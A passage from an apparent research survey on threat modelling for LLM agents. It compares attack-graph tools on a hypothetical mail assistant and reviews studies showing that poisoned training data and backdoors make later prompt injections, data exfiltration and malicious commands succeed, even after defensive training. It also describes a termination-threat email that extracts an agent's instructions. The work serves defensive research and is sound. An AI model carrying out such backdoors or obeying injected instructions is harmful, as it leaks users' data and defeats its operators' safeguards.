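| AgentLens | As a component on the path | None, since paths start from outside inputs |
| AGATE | As fallible, with no authority of its own | None, since the attacker is the user or controls outside content |

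NVIDIA's chain at least includes poisoned training data, but the attack on the mail assistant would go through the poison stage twice, first with the dataset and later with the email. The chain cannot show that the dataset made the email more likely to work.

In the promptware chain, a backdoor would affect the privilege escalation stage. Brodt and colleagues observe that initial access may be enough if the model would carry out the request under normal conditions. A model trained to obey a certain phrase might carry out a request containing it, so the attacker could skip the jailbreak. The attack would then cross fewer stages than the same theft from a clean model, though it would need more preparation.

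Dehghantanha's trusted base consists of the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security, and it includes the model's weights. The survey also describes attackers who poison a model before release. These are compatible, because "trusted" here means that the system relies on the weights, whether or not they deserve it. But the survey's measure of exposure can't register the difference. Privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of edges between an untrusted input and a privileged action:

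PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

If the mail assistant's graph runs from email to reader to planner to sending a message, the distance is three. A backdoor that makes all three agents more obedient doesn't change that distance, because every edge counts as one, however easily an attacker can cross it.

AgentLens has a related problem because it looks for weaknesses in code and vulnerability reports, while a backdoor is in the model's weights. Its test conversations almost certainly wouldn't contain the trigger phrase. If the model refused the test email, AgentLens would leave that path unconfirmed, and the company might reasonably repair the confirmed paths first. The unconfirmed path could still be useful, since it shows what an attacker could reach if the model stopped refusing.

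Attack Flow is the only one of the six that can easily show the dataset, the surviving backdoor and the email as connected parts of one attack, but the analyst has to suspect the connection first. The tool automatically suggests ATT&CK techniques, which are unlikely to lead anyone from a hostile email back to a training set.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Supporters of these methods can still cite OWASP's argument that a well-built system limits the damage from a fooled model, whatever fooled it. NVIDIA argues that controls on tools and data flows can often contain an attacker. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker will get in and to limit the later stages of the attack. Dehghantanha recommends giving each agent only the tools and permissions it needs, so that its actions stay within bounds even if an attacker controls its plans.

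Brodt and colleagues cite a simple version of this argument from the software developer Simon Willison. An attacker can steal data through an AI application that takes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three should stop the theft.

Blocking untrusted input is less effective if the model has been tampered with, because the harmful instruction can already be in the weights and the trigger can be a phrase that an honest customer happens to use. Cutting off the sensitive data or the outside communication would still work, but the mail assistant needs both to answer customers, so the company can only restrict them.

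Restrictions that rely on the model can fail when the model does. In their survey, Brodt and colleagues describe a defense that requires several agents to agree before any of them acts, but they warn that it is vulnerable when the agents fail together. The mail company's three agents would fail together if their shared model had a backdoor. Dehghantanha suggests having a separate "critic" model review an agent's plans, which would help only if the critic didn't have the same flaw.

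Controls written in ordinary code avoid this problem but have other gaps. AGATE's authorization check would probably let the theft through, because the sender has general permission to write to outside addresses. The remaining check searches for copied text, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting or translation can defeat it. An attacker who can train a backdoor into a model might also train it to disguise what it steals. AGATE is designed to decode some common disguises, but the experiments didn't test this. A fixed list of permitted recipients would be much harder to get around, but it would block replies to the new customers who regularly write to the company. Brodt and colleagues similarly found in their survey that every defense that prevented a threat outright made the application considerably less useful.

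Containment also does little to help the company decide what to repair. If AGATE blocked an attempted theft, its record would link the hostile email to the outgoing message. Staff could easily classify the incident as prompt injection, block the sender and keep using the same model.

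## The case for attack graphs

Supporters of attack graphs argue that the importance of a weakness depends on what it combines with in a particular system, so nobody can judge it properly in isolation. For example, the mail assistant's permission to write to outside addresses becomes dangerous when its model follows instructions in an attacker's email.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to prefer attack graphs to traditional risk assessments. Traditional assessments analyze each flaw separately, while a graph also records how flaws interact and how an attacker moves between machines. They also give a flaw the same severity wherever it occurs, without taking account of the system around it as a graph does. In the paper's example, an attacker can change a file. The damage may stay on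 one machine if the file is an ordinary one, but if a model learns from it, the attacker can influence the model's decisions and the damage spreads to wherever the company uses the model. A tool that records only file permissions can't distinguish the two cases.

Graphs can also help a defender choose what to repair. In their survey, Tayouri and colleagues describe researchers who used attack graphs to find the cheapest set of flaws to patch so that no path reaches a critical machine. Others used the graphs to work out how few intrusion sensors would cover every path, or to show that separate alerts came from a single attack. The mail company could use a graph to connect alerts in this way if staff had blamed an attempted theft on prompt injection alone, but the graph would have to extend back to the dataset.

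### How MulVAL derives a graph

MulVAL, the tool behind most of this work, starts with facts about a network. Scanners check each machine for known flaws and record what software it runs. Firewall settings show which machines can contact each other, and administrators specify who may access which data. Ou and colleagues wrote all of this in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. In shortened form, three facts about a web server might be:

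```
vulExists(webServer, httpd).
networkService(webServer, httpd, 80).
hacl(internet, webServer, 80).
```

These mean that a program called httpd on the web server has a known flaw, that it listens on port 80, and that the firewall lets internet traffic reach that port. "hacl" stands for "host access control list".

Interaction rules turn facts into conclusions. Every rule has the form

L₀ :- L₁, ..., Lₙ

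which means that if L₁ to Lₙ are all true, then L₀ is true as well. Names that start with a capital letter are variables, so one rule can apply to any machine, program or attacker. The rule for breaking into a server from a distance, again shortened, is:

```
execCode(Attacker, Host) :-
    networkService(Host, Program, Port),
    vulExists(Host, Program),
    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Port).
```

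An attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a program that listens on a port, the program has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, and the attacker can send traffic to that port. The full rule also records the network protocol and the user account that the attacker gains.

MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, treats each conclusion as a new fact, and continues until nothing more follows. The file-server example is part of a longer derivation by Ou and colleagues, which has six steps:

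1. The attacker is on the internet, and the firewall lets internet traffic through to the web server, so the attacker can reach the web server.
2. The web server's program has a flaw, so the attacker can run code there.
3. The firewall lets the web server contact the file server, so the attacker can now contact it too.
4. The attacker changes files on the file server, either through a flaw in its software or through loose settings.
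5. A workstation loads shared programs from the file server, so the attacker can replace one of those programs.
6. Someone at the workstation runs the replaced program, and the attacker takes control of the workstation.

The last two steps are similar to a training-time compromise because in both, the attacker plants something that does no damage until the victim uses it. MulVAL's rule counts the attack as successful once the attacker can change the file, although the user might never run the program. A logical attack graph therefore shows which attacks are possible, and an analyst needs other information to judge which are likely.

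MulVAL then compares the access it derived with the company's policy and reports anything the policy doesn't allow. When Ou and colleagues ran it on a real network with hundreds of users, it found a policy violation caused by software flaws, and the administrators took action. This first version could print separate attack paths but not a complete graph. For the later version, Ou and colleagues changed the reasoning engine to record every derivation step, and a second program turns that record into the graph's nodes and edges.

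Because the rules describe general methods, such as planting a Trojan horse, analysts can usually account for a newly reported flaw by adding a fact, without writing a new rule. They can also enter facts they only suspect. According to Tayouri and colleagues, MulVAL has a predicate for hypothetical bugs, which lets an analyst see what an attacker could reach if some program had an undiscovered flaw. The mail company could similarly assume that a backdoor survived later training and see what follows.

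The rules can only be as detailed as the databases they are based on. Ou and colleagues wrote no exploit rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the database they used didn't specify which data. The flaws they covered, which let an attacker gain privileges or shut down a service, made up 84 percent of the total. The omission matters more for AI systems, where leaked data is often the main concern.

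### The formal definition

Bitton and colleagues define a logical attack graph as a tuple. In slightly simplified notation, it is

AG = (R, P, D, E, L, g)

where

- P is the set of primitive facts, which the analyst or a scanner supplies
- R is the set of derivation nodes, each of which applies an interaction rule and needs all of its incoming facts (AND)
- D is the set of derived facts, each of which needs only one of its incoming derivations (OR)
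- E ⊆ ((P ∪ D) × R) ∪ (R × D) is the set of edges
- L assigns a label to each node
- g is the attacker's goal.

The condition on E means that facts lead only to rules, and rules lead only to derived facts. Every link between two facts therefore needs a rule. In the file-server example, P = {W, M, N}, R = {A, B} and D = {G}, with G as the goal. The six edges are W→A, M→A, W→B, N→B, A→G and B→G. (Ou and colleagues draw the arrows the other way, from each result to what it depends on, but the meaning is the same.)

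Ou and colleagues also note that these graphs can express the cause of each result only as a propositional formula, which is a combination of true-or-false statements. They had found no situation where this was a problem, because attacks on networks nearly always start from a misconfiguration that is either present or absent. This is less obviously true of language models, since a model that obeys three in ten hostile emails doesn't fit neatly under "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

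Researchers have nevertheless added a lot to MulVAL. Tayouri and colleagues found 38 papers that had extended it by early 2022, to cover areas such as cloud computing, infected USB drives and 3D printers. Of these, 21 added new rules, bringing the total to 257 rules for attack procedures. The machine-learning extension by Bitton and colleagues was one of the largest additions, with more than 50 rules.

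### Adding a training pipeline

Bitton and colleagues wanted to model machine learning as large companies practice it, using Uber's and Google's internal platforms as references. A researcher might train a model by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset, but a company running models in production keeps collecting data, retrains often and deploys the new versions automatically. An attacker who can change the data can therefore corrupt the next model without touching the current one.

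Earlier extensions of MulVAL couldn't represent this because they had no way to record which model learns from which data. Bitton and colleagues added facts for each model, the algorithm and training data behind it, and the machines that store them. Other facts describe jobs that convert data, such as one that reads raw records on one machine and writes the results to another. If the company uses a computer cluster, further rules extend the facts about data and jobs to every worker machine, so the graph can include a break-in at any of them. Bitton and colleagues also added facts for the program that monitors a model's accuracy and for the machine that starts retraining.

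The extension lets MulVAL derive an attacker's access and knowledge. For example, an attacker who can read the file that stores a model has access to the model and therefore knows which model it is. If the model is public, like the mail company's open-weight model, the attacker knows this without breaking into anything.

One of the rules for poisoning has ten preconditions. There must be a malicious person and a model to attack. The attacker must know the model's task and have similar data, to train a substitute model and use it to design poisoned examples. Those examples must also work on the target. The attacker must be able to write to both the training data and its labels, the target must be vulnerable to poisoning, and the company must retrain it continually. Finally, the attacker must be able to query the retrained model, because the attack succeeds only when the model receives the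 chosen input and misclassifies it. This last precondition is a limited link between training and deployment.

Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on a simplified network with eight components. A web server hosts the company's public website, and a prediction service answers queries using the model. A client application, which the attacker may control, sends those queries from the internet. On the internal network, a feature store holds the training data, a training server produces a new model every hour, and a repository keeps the trained models. One firewall separates the internet from the web server and prediction service. A second firewall separates those two from the internal network but lets both contact the feature store.

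The web server has a flaw that lets an outsider run code on it. The feature store is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker alters a database by sending it specially written input. From these facts, MulVAL produced a graph with two main paths to a misclassification.

| Step | Path through the prediction service | Path through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach the prediction service from the internet | Reach the web server from the internet |
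| 2 | Query the model through the client application | Use the web server's flaw to take control of it |
| 3 | Use the model's answers to craft an input that it misclassifies | Contact the feature store from the web server |
| 4 | | Change the training data by SQL injection |
| 5 | | Poison the next model and send it the chosen input |

This company could learn from a technique list that poisoning requires write access to the training data. The graph shows that the attacker would get that access through a flaw in the public website. The website's team may not know that the model depends on it. As the network stands, patching the web server would close the path through the training data. The prediction service can also contact the feature store, but it has no flaw that would let an attacker take it over.

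The same patch would not block the shorter path, because the company wants clients to query the model. Bitton and colleagues' scores rank that path as the greater risk, since the attacker needs fewer flaws to complete it.

The demonstration shows that the rules can represent a mixture of ordinary hacking and attacks on machine learning, but not that they would find an attack nobody expected, because the researchers chose both the flaws and the rules. They also limited the analysis to one kind of threat and two attack techniques to keep the graph readable. Someone also has to specify that the model is vulnerable to poisoning. A scanner can recognize an outdated web server, but no comparable scanner existed for a model that learns too readily from bad examples.

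The poisoning rule would need small changes to fit the mail company. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the poisoned examples come from a public website. The company trained its model a fixed number of times, so the condition about continual retraining doesn't hold. A bigger problem is that the rule ends with the model giving a wrong answer, such as labeling a malicious file as harmless. None of the eight threat categories that Bitton and colleagues list involves a model that follows an attacker's instructions and uses tools to carry them out.

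### Adding agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents. Its facts describe a network of agents much as MulVAL's original facts describe a network of machines.

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| inputAgent, outputAgent | The agent that receives the user's request, and the one that produces the final text or action |
| hacl | A direct connection between two agents, and whether it uses memory or passes output straight on |
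| dataFlow | An indirect connection through shared storage |
| execCode | A tool that an agent can use |
| externalInteraction | An agent's contact with something outside, such as a website or mail server |
| llmEngine | The model that an agent runs on |
| vulExists | An attack that is known to work on a model |
| missingGuardrail | A protection that an agent lacks, such as a filter on its input |

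Some names mean something different in ATAG than in the original MulVAL. For example, "execCode" in MulVAL means that an attacker can run code on a machine, which is a serious result, but in ATAG it lists a tool that an agent is supposed to have.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on two applications, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One is a trip planner with three agents. The first agent works out the city, dates and interests from the user's request, the second researches the city online, and the third writes the itinerary.

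In the attack, a user asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker slips in an instruction for the planner to prefer a certain travel blog. The first agent passes this on as if it were one of the user's wishes. The second agent visits the blog, which contains invisible text praising some bars and restaurants (one of them with coordinates in the Austrian Alps). The third agent puts these in the itinerary, directing the traveler to a place the attacker has chosen.

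ATAG represents the attack with three rules.

| Agent | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City selection | It receives the user's request; its model is open to malicious links; it has no input filter | Vulnerable to prompt injection |
| Travel research | The agent before it is vulnerable to prompt injection; its model can be led to contact a malicious source; it has internet access | Vulnerable to excessive agency |
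| Itinerary generation | The agent before it is vulnerable to excessive agency; its model accepts malicious content that was retrieved for it; it produces the final answer | Vulnerable to misinformation |

Each result is a precondition of the next rule, so the graph is a single chain. If the developers added an input filter to the first agent, one fact would disappear, and MulVAL could no longer derive the dangerous itinerary. Supporters want to use graphs to find repairs like this, since the easiest one may be two agents before the itinerary agent, which does the visible damage.

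The example also shows how much an attack graph depends on its rules. According to ATAG's second rule, the research agent is at risk only if the agent before it is vulnerable to prompt injection. But the research agent might find the hostile blog through an ordinary search, even if nobody tampered with the user's request. This route would still be open after the developers installed the filter, even though the graph would show no path. The first rule is also incomplete, because it has no precondition for how the attacker got a sentence into someone else's request.

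Small errors in the facts can also hide a path. The paper's printed facts call the research agent "travelResearch" in some places and "travelRsrch" in others, presumably to save space. Datalog would treat these as two different agents, and the derivation would stop there.

The second application answers email and is closer to the mail company's assistant. It has five agents. An orchestrator assigns the work, a fetcher retrieves messages, a categorizer and a prioritizer sort them, and a drafter writes and sends replies.

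After some harmless test messages, the attacker sends two hostile emails. The first threatens the categorizer with termination unless it includes its hidden instructions in its output. The categorizer complies, and the drafter sends the instructions to the attacker. The second has an urgent subject line and asks for a list of recent messages with subjects like "Sensitive" or "Confidential", including the first 50 characters of each. The drafter, which has permission to search the mailbox and send replies, finds the messages and replies with the list.

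In the graph for this attack, the drafter can leak both instructions and data, and the rule for leaking data requires that the instructions leak first. The leaked instructions are therefore an enabling node, like the leaks that OWASP's 2026 list treats as an amplifier, but ATAG's rule is stricter because it makes the leak a requirement. That is probably too strict, because an attacker might guess well enough to write a working email without seeing the instructions. But in a plain logical graph, whoever writes the rule has to either make the leak essential or leave it out.

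Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated, but they wrote the rules with those attacks in mind, which weakens the evidence. One of the results in the email graph is "vulnerable to stressful manipulation", which fits little besides the termination threat. MulVAL's original rules were useful partly because they were general. If every new trick needs its own rule, an attack graph loses some of that advantage and depends on its maintainers almost as much as a technique list does. The email graph also has no result for the prioritizer, even though the attacker chose the urgent subject line to influence it.

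### A database of weaknesses in models

MulVAL could draw on public databases of software flaws. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. At publication, their database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three earlier papers and the team's own experiments.

Each record names an attack, the model version it worked on, the tools and permissions the model had, the kind of harm and, where available, the attack success rate. It also gives an OWASP category and a tactic and technique based on ATLAS. The graph uses the vocabulary of technique lists and adds information they leave out. Gandhi and colleagues complain that ATLAS describes techniques without specifying the model versions or exact attack procedures, and an analyst needs both to decide whether a fact applies to a particular system.

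The database was far too small to show that a system is safe. With 44 records for 37 versions, most versions can have only one record. If a model has no record of some attack, most likely either nobody has tried it or nobody has entered the result.

The mail company would also find no record of its model in any public database, because it fine-tuned that version itself. It could use the records for the original open-weight model, but only by assuming that its own training had changed nothing important, and the public dataset puts that assumption in doubt. Otherwise, the company would have to test the model itself, and its tests could easily miss a backdoor if nobody knew the trigger phrase.

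Among the published sample records, the attack closest to a backdoor is Phantom, which targets a version of Meta's Llama 3. The attacker places a single malicious file in the collection of documents that the model searches. When a user's question contains the trigger, the file diverts the model from its task. The record calls this "backdoor poisoning", but deleting the file would end the attack, which would not be true of a backdoor in the model's weights. None of ATAG's facts describes a model that someone tampered with before deployment.

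### Attack-defense trees for unfinished systems

Attack graphs need a lot of information about the system. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, point out that details such as known flaws and network access rules are often available only late in development. By then, a design may be expensive to change. They instead use attack-defense trees, which are attack trees with countermeasures attached to the steps they make harder.

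Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and uses outside tools. They drew a separate tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. The steps in the trees come from a taxonomy they had assembled from ATLAS, the OWASP LLM list and ordinary threats to infrastructure, so technique lists again supplied the material for a more structured model.

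Each path has preconditions followed by an execution step. Nagaraja and Bahsi connect the two with a "sequential AND", which requires both to happen in that order, while an ordinary AND node doesn't record the order. For prompt injection, the precondition is control over what reaches the model. The attacker can gain it by stealing a user's login, infecting a user's computer, stealing an access key or intercepting the traffic, or may already have it as a malicious user. The execution step is the injection, which the attacker performs either directly or through something the assistant trusts, such as a translation service.

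This supplies the precondition missing from ATAG's trip planner. It also shows why a sensible repair can achieve little. If the hospital blocks one of five ways to control the input, the attacker still has four. Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores fell much further when they strengthened all five preconditions than when they strengthened only one. For the mail assistant, however, this part of the tree would be almost trivial, because anyone can send the company an email.

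One branch of the trees, under interference with medical procedures, covers poisoning the training data, replacing the whole model, and stealing the model or its data. The conditions for poisoning include access to the training data, a scheduled round of retraining, and a lack of filtering. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention backdoors triggered by a phrase or by some attribute of a patient. Their trees cover training, prompts and the software that coordinates the assistant's tools.

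But the tampering and prompt-injection branches are alternatives under an OR node, so an attacker can reach the goal either by corrupting the model or by injecting a prompt. The tree has no path for an attacker who corrupts the model so that a later injection will work.

The tree for leaked health records is the closest of the three to the theft from the mail assistant. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe four routes: compromising a user's session, compromising the model's session, extracting memorized training data, and working out whether a patient's record was in the training data. They include no route through a tampered model. If the mail company copied this tree, it would find the hostile email but not the poisoned dataset.

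### The missing connection

Between them, the three models contain most of what an analyst would need for the mail assistant.

| Model | Tampering during training | Prompts and agents | What the tampering leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | Facts for data, training jobs, retraining and write access | None | A wrong classification |
| Gandhi and colleagues | None; the nearest record is about a poisoned document | Facts for agents, connections, tools, guardrails and known weaknesses | Not applicable |
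| Nagaraja and Bahsi | A branch of its own, with backdoors | Separate branches | Harmful medical guidance or loss of access |

The same separation appears outside graphs and trees. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) surveyed threats to AI agents and put indirect prompt injection in one family and backdoors and poisoning in another. They attribute the families to different main causes but identify one factor that amplifies both.

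If an analyst used ATAG to model the reader, planner and sender, the path from the hostile email to the theft would depend on "vulExists" facts, which record that the company's model is vulnerable to certain attacks. These are primitive facts, which the analyst looks up or tests for and then enters, and MulVAL doesn't check their source.

The rules by Bitton and colleagues have the opposite limitation. With a few changes, they could derive that an outsider can write to the training data and that the company will train on it. But their conclusion would be a misclassification, which ATAG's rules can't use. Connecting the two rule sets would take a rule that infers from a poisoned dataset that the model is more open to prompt injection. Datalog would accept such a rule whether or not it was true, so an analyst would first need evidence that tampering during training makes later attacks succeed.

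## Do training-time compromises make later attacks succeed?

In several experiments they do, sometimes by a wide margin. To measure the effect, researchers can give the same hostile input to two versions of a model, one with tampered training and one without:

uplift = attack success rate with tampering − attack success rate without it

A high success rate against a tampered model proves little by itself, because the attack might work equally well on a clean one.

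### A general weakness to injected instructions

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, measured this uplift directly. They tampered with alignment data, the examples developers use late in training to make a model helpful and safe. Each poisoned example in their attack, PoisonedAlign, contains a request followed by an injected one, and the training favors an answer to the injected request.

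They aligned four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples, then repeated the training with 100 poisoned examples added (10%). To test the results, they used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. Each task served both as the user's request and as the attacker's, which gave 49 pairs. On the strict measure, an attack succeeds only if the model does the injected task correctly and leaves the user's task undone. The looser measure ignores the user's task. These are the average scores for one of the two alignment datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

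| Model | Strict, clean | Strict, poisoned | Loose, clean | Loose, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Every score rose, but Falcon's rose much less than Llama-3's. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 and Gemma were more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions in general.

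The two measures also differ for Llama-3, whose strict score rose by 0.33 and loose score by only 0.15. More than half of the strict increase therefore came from the model abandoning the user's task. The loose measure is more relevant to the mail assistant, because a thief doesn't mind if the reader also summarizes the email properly, and might prefer it, since nobody would notice anything wrong.

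Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the tampering. Llama-3 scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after clean alignment and 63.6% after poisoned alignment. Its scores on a set of math problems were 76.6% and 75.3%, respectively.

PoisonedAlign makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection in general, rather than planting a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The poisoned examples all used one style of injection, but the models also became more vulnerable to four other styles. When the researchers adapted an earlier attack that plants a trigger word, Llama-3 became no easier to inject. At the mail company, this kind of tampering would help anyone who sent a hostile email, including criminals who didn't know about the poisoned dataset. Staff also couldn't protect the assistant by filtering out one phrase.

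The mail company followed the poisoned alignment with training against prompt injection. Shao and colleagues didn't, so their results don't show whether the weakness would survive that second round of training.

### Models trained to resist injection

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested a sequence much like the mail company's. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of which taught the models to obey any instruction enclosed by a trigger phrase. They then trained the models to resist prompt injection on about 20,000 more examples.

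The study compared two kinds of defensive training. StruQ teaches a model to answer the original instruction when the accompanying data contains another instruction. SecAlign also shows the model the answer the attacker wants and trains it to prefer the correct one.

In the phishing task, an injected instruction told the model to output a fraudulent web address, and the attack counted as successful if the address appeared in the answer. The table gives the success rates for Llama3-8B over 500 samples. The ordinary injections didn't contain the trigger, so they are the baseline.

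| Defense | Simplest injection | Strongest ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger | Gain over the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| StruQ | 0.8% | 39.4% | 100% | 60.6 points |
| SecAlign | 0% | 0% | 98.2% | 98.2 points |

When the model had no defense, the backdoor didn't help an attacker who already had the strongest injection, but every attack that succeeded against SecAlign relied on it. Poisoning therefore adds little where injection already works and matters most where a defense blocks ordinary injection. The mail company could see every ordinary injection fail in its own tests and still be vulnerable to an attack that uses a backdoor.

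The same pattern appears in a test where the model had instructions to keep a password secret. After SecAlign training, ordinary injections still got the password from Mistral-7B up to 55.8% of the time, and the trigger raised this only to 63.5%. On Llama3-8B, the best ordinary injection succeeded 11.5% of the time, and the trigger raised this to 59.1%.

The defenses still blocked some triggered attacks. When the injected instruction asked for an advertisement, SecAlign cut the triggered attack's success rate on Mistral to 50%. On Qwen2-7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 2%, but at 0.1% the triggered phishing attack succeeded only about 70% of the time, and StruQ reduced that to about 7%.

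Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the models by blending their weights with those of the clean originals and then training the result on clean data. This eliminated the phishing attack on Llama3, but the advertisement attack still worked half the time on that model and over 90% of the time on the other two. The mail company could try the same repair if it trusted the open-weight model it started from.

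### Agents that act on what they read

The phishing test produces only text on a screen, whereas *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in coding agents that produce tool calls, which the surrounding software executes directly.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested agents that could send a user's private data to a remote server. Developers often train such agents on records of a stronger "teacher" agent at work. In the researchers' most unusual attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. If the teacher obeys, its mistake becomes a training example for the smaller agent. One prompt injection causes a training-time compromise, which then helps later injections succeed. OWASP's poisoning entry covers only the first of these steps.

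The researchers then gave the smaller agent the same injected instruction that had worked on the teacher. On τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data, and the attack's success rate rose from 17% before the poisoned training to 100% afterward. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, poisoned examples made up 2.3% of the data, and the success rate rose from 41% to about 92%.

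These increases are large, but the poisoned records may not account for all of them. The earlier figures come from agents before fine-tuning, not from agents fine-tuned on clean records. Fine-tuning also made the agents more capable. On τ-Bench, for instance, the share of tasks completed rose from 23% to 44%. An agent that has learned to use its tools may also be better able to leak data with them.

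Boisvert and colleagues also checked whether further training would remove a backdoor. They took agents trained on datasets with 25% or 50% poisoned examples and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded over 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena.

In another test, a poisoned agent received rewards for completing tasks in which the trigger was absent. Its completion rate rose by about ten percentage points, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. This makes sense because the reward depended only on finishing the task, which the agent could do while also leaking data.

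Earlier work supports the same conclusion. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), attacks in the BadAgent study had success rates above 85% on agents that operate computers, browse and shop, and fine-tuning on clean data generally left the rates above 90%. BadAgent's main experiments used no more than 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to contribute to most datasets.

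*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent can still recognize a trigger after cleaning has stopped it from carrying out the malicious action. A company that tests only for the action could not detect this.

### Triggers that the victim supplies

The trigger can come from an unwitting user instead of the attacker. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the triggers are terms that a user might naturally include in a question about a particular subject. The backdoored agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends it out disguised as a search query, and still gives a helpful answer. At the mail company, a customer could set off such a backdoor by asking an ordinary question.

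*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of trigger with one the attacker has to inject. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

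One trigger was an ordinary file path that contained a company's name and could appear in the user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Injected rare string |
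|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never produced the command. The poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The rare string is the closer comparison for an attack by email, and its results are much less alarming. Its highest success rate is 10.5%, but that allows 32 tries, so a single attempt would succeed less often. An attacker could send many emails, but each one would give staff another chance to notice. The file-path results are also more worrying because the attacker wouldn't need to send anything. Filters on incoming email would not help, although restricting which commands the agent may run still could.

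### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters more than the percentage of the training data an attacker controls. Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly by that percentage, which implied that larger training sets should offer some protection.

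The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

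The same held for fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

The other fine-tuning experiments are also easier to compare by count. PoisonedAlign's 10% was 100 examples. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 0.5% was 500 examples, which worked well, and 0.1% was 100, which left a fragile backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found a sharp threshold on τ-Bench when they added poisoned records directly. The attack never succeeded with 40 records, but it succeeded about 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. A reasonable guess is therefore that an attacker would have to slip a few hundred examples into the mail company's dataset.

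The figure of 250 documents applies less well to attacks that start in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a similar one. Hu and colleagues included those stages. With 2,500 poisoned documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the injected trigger on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 200 times as many. Planting a backdoor that triggers a harmful action and survives later training seems to take many more poisoned documents than planting one that produces gibberish.

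### When clean data strengthens the poison

More clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which were written without the German instruction and for prompts that mentioned another name or no name. Trained on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

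In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can't learn which one goes with the hidden trait. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the fraction of the trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present, and nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger, where c is much larger than a.

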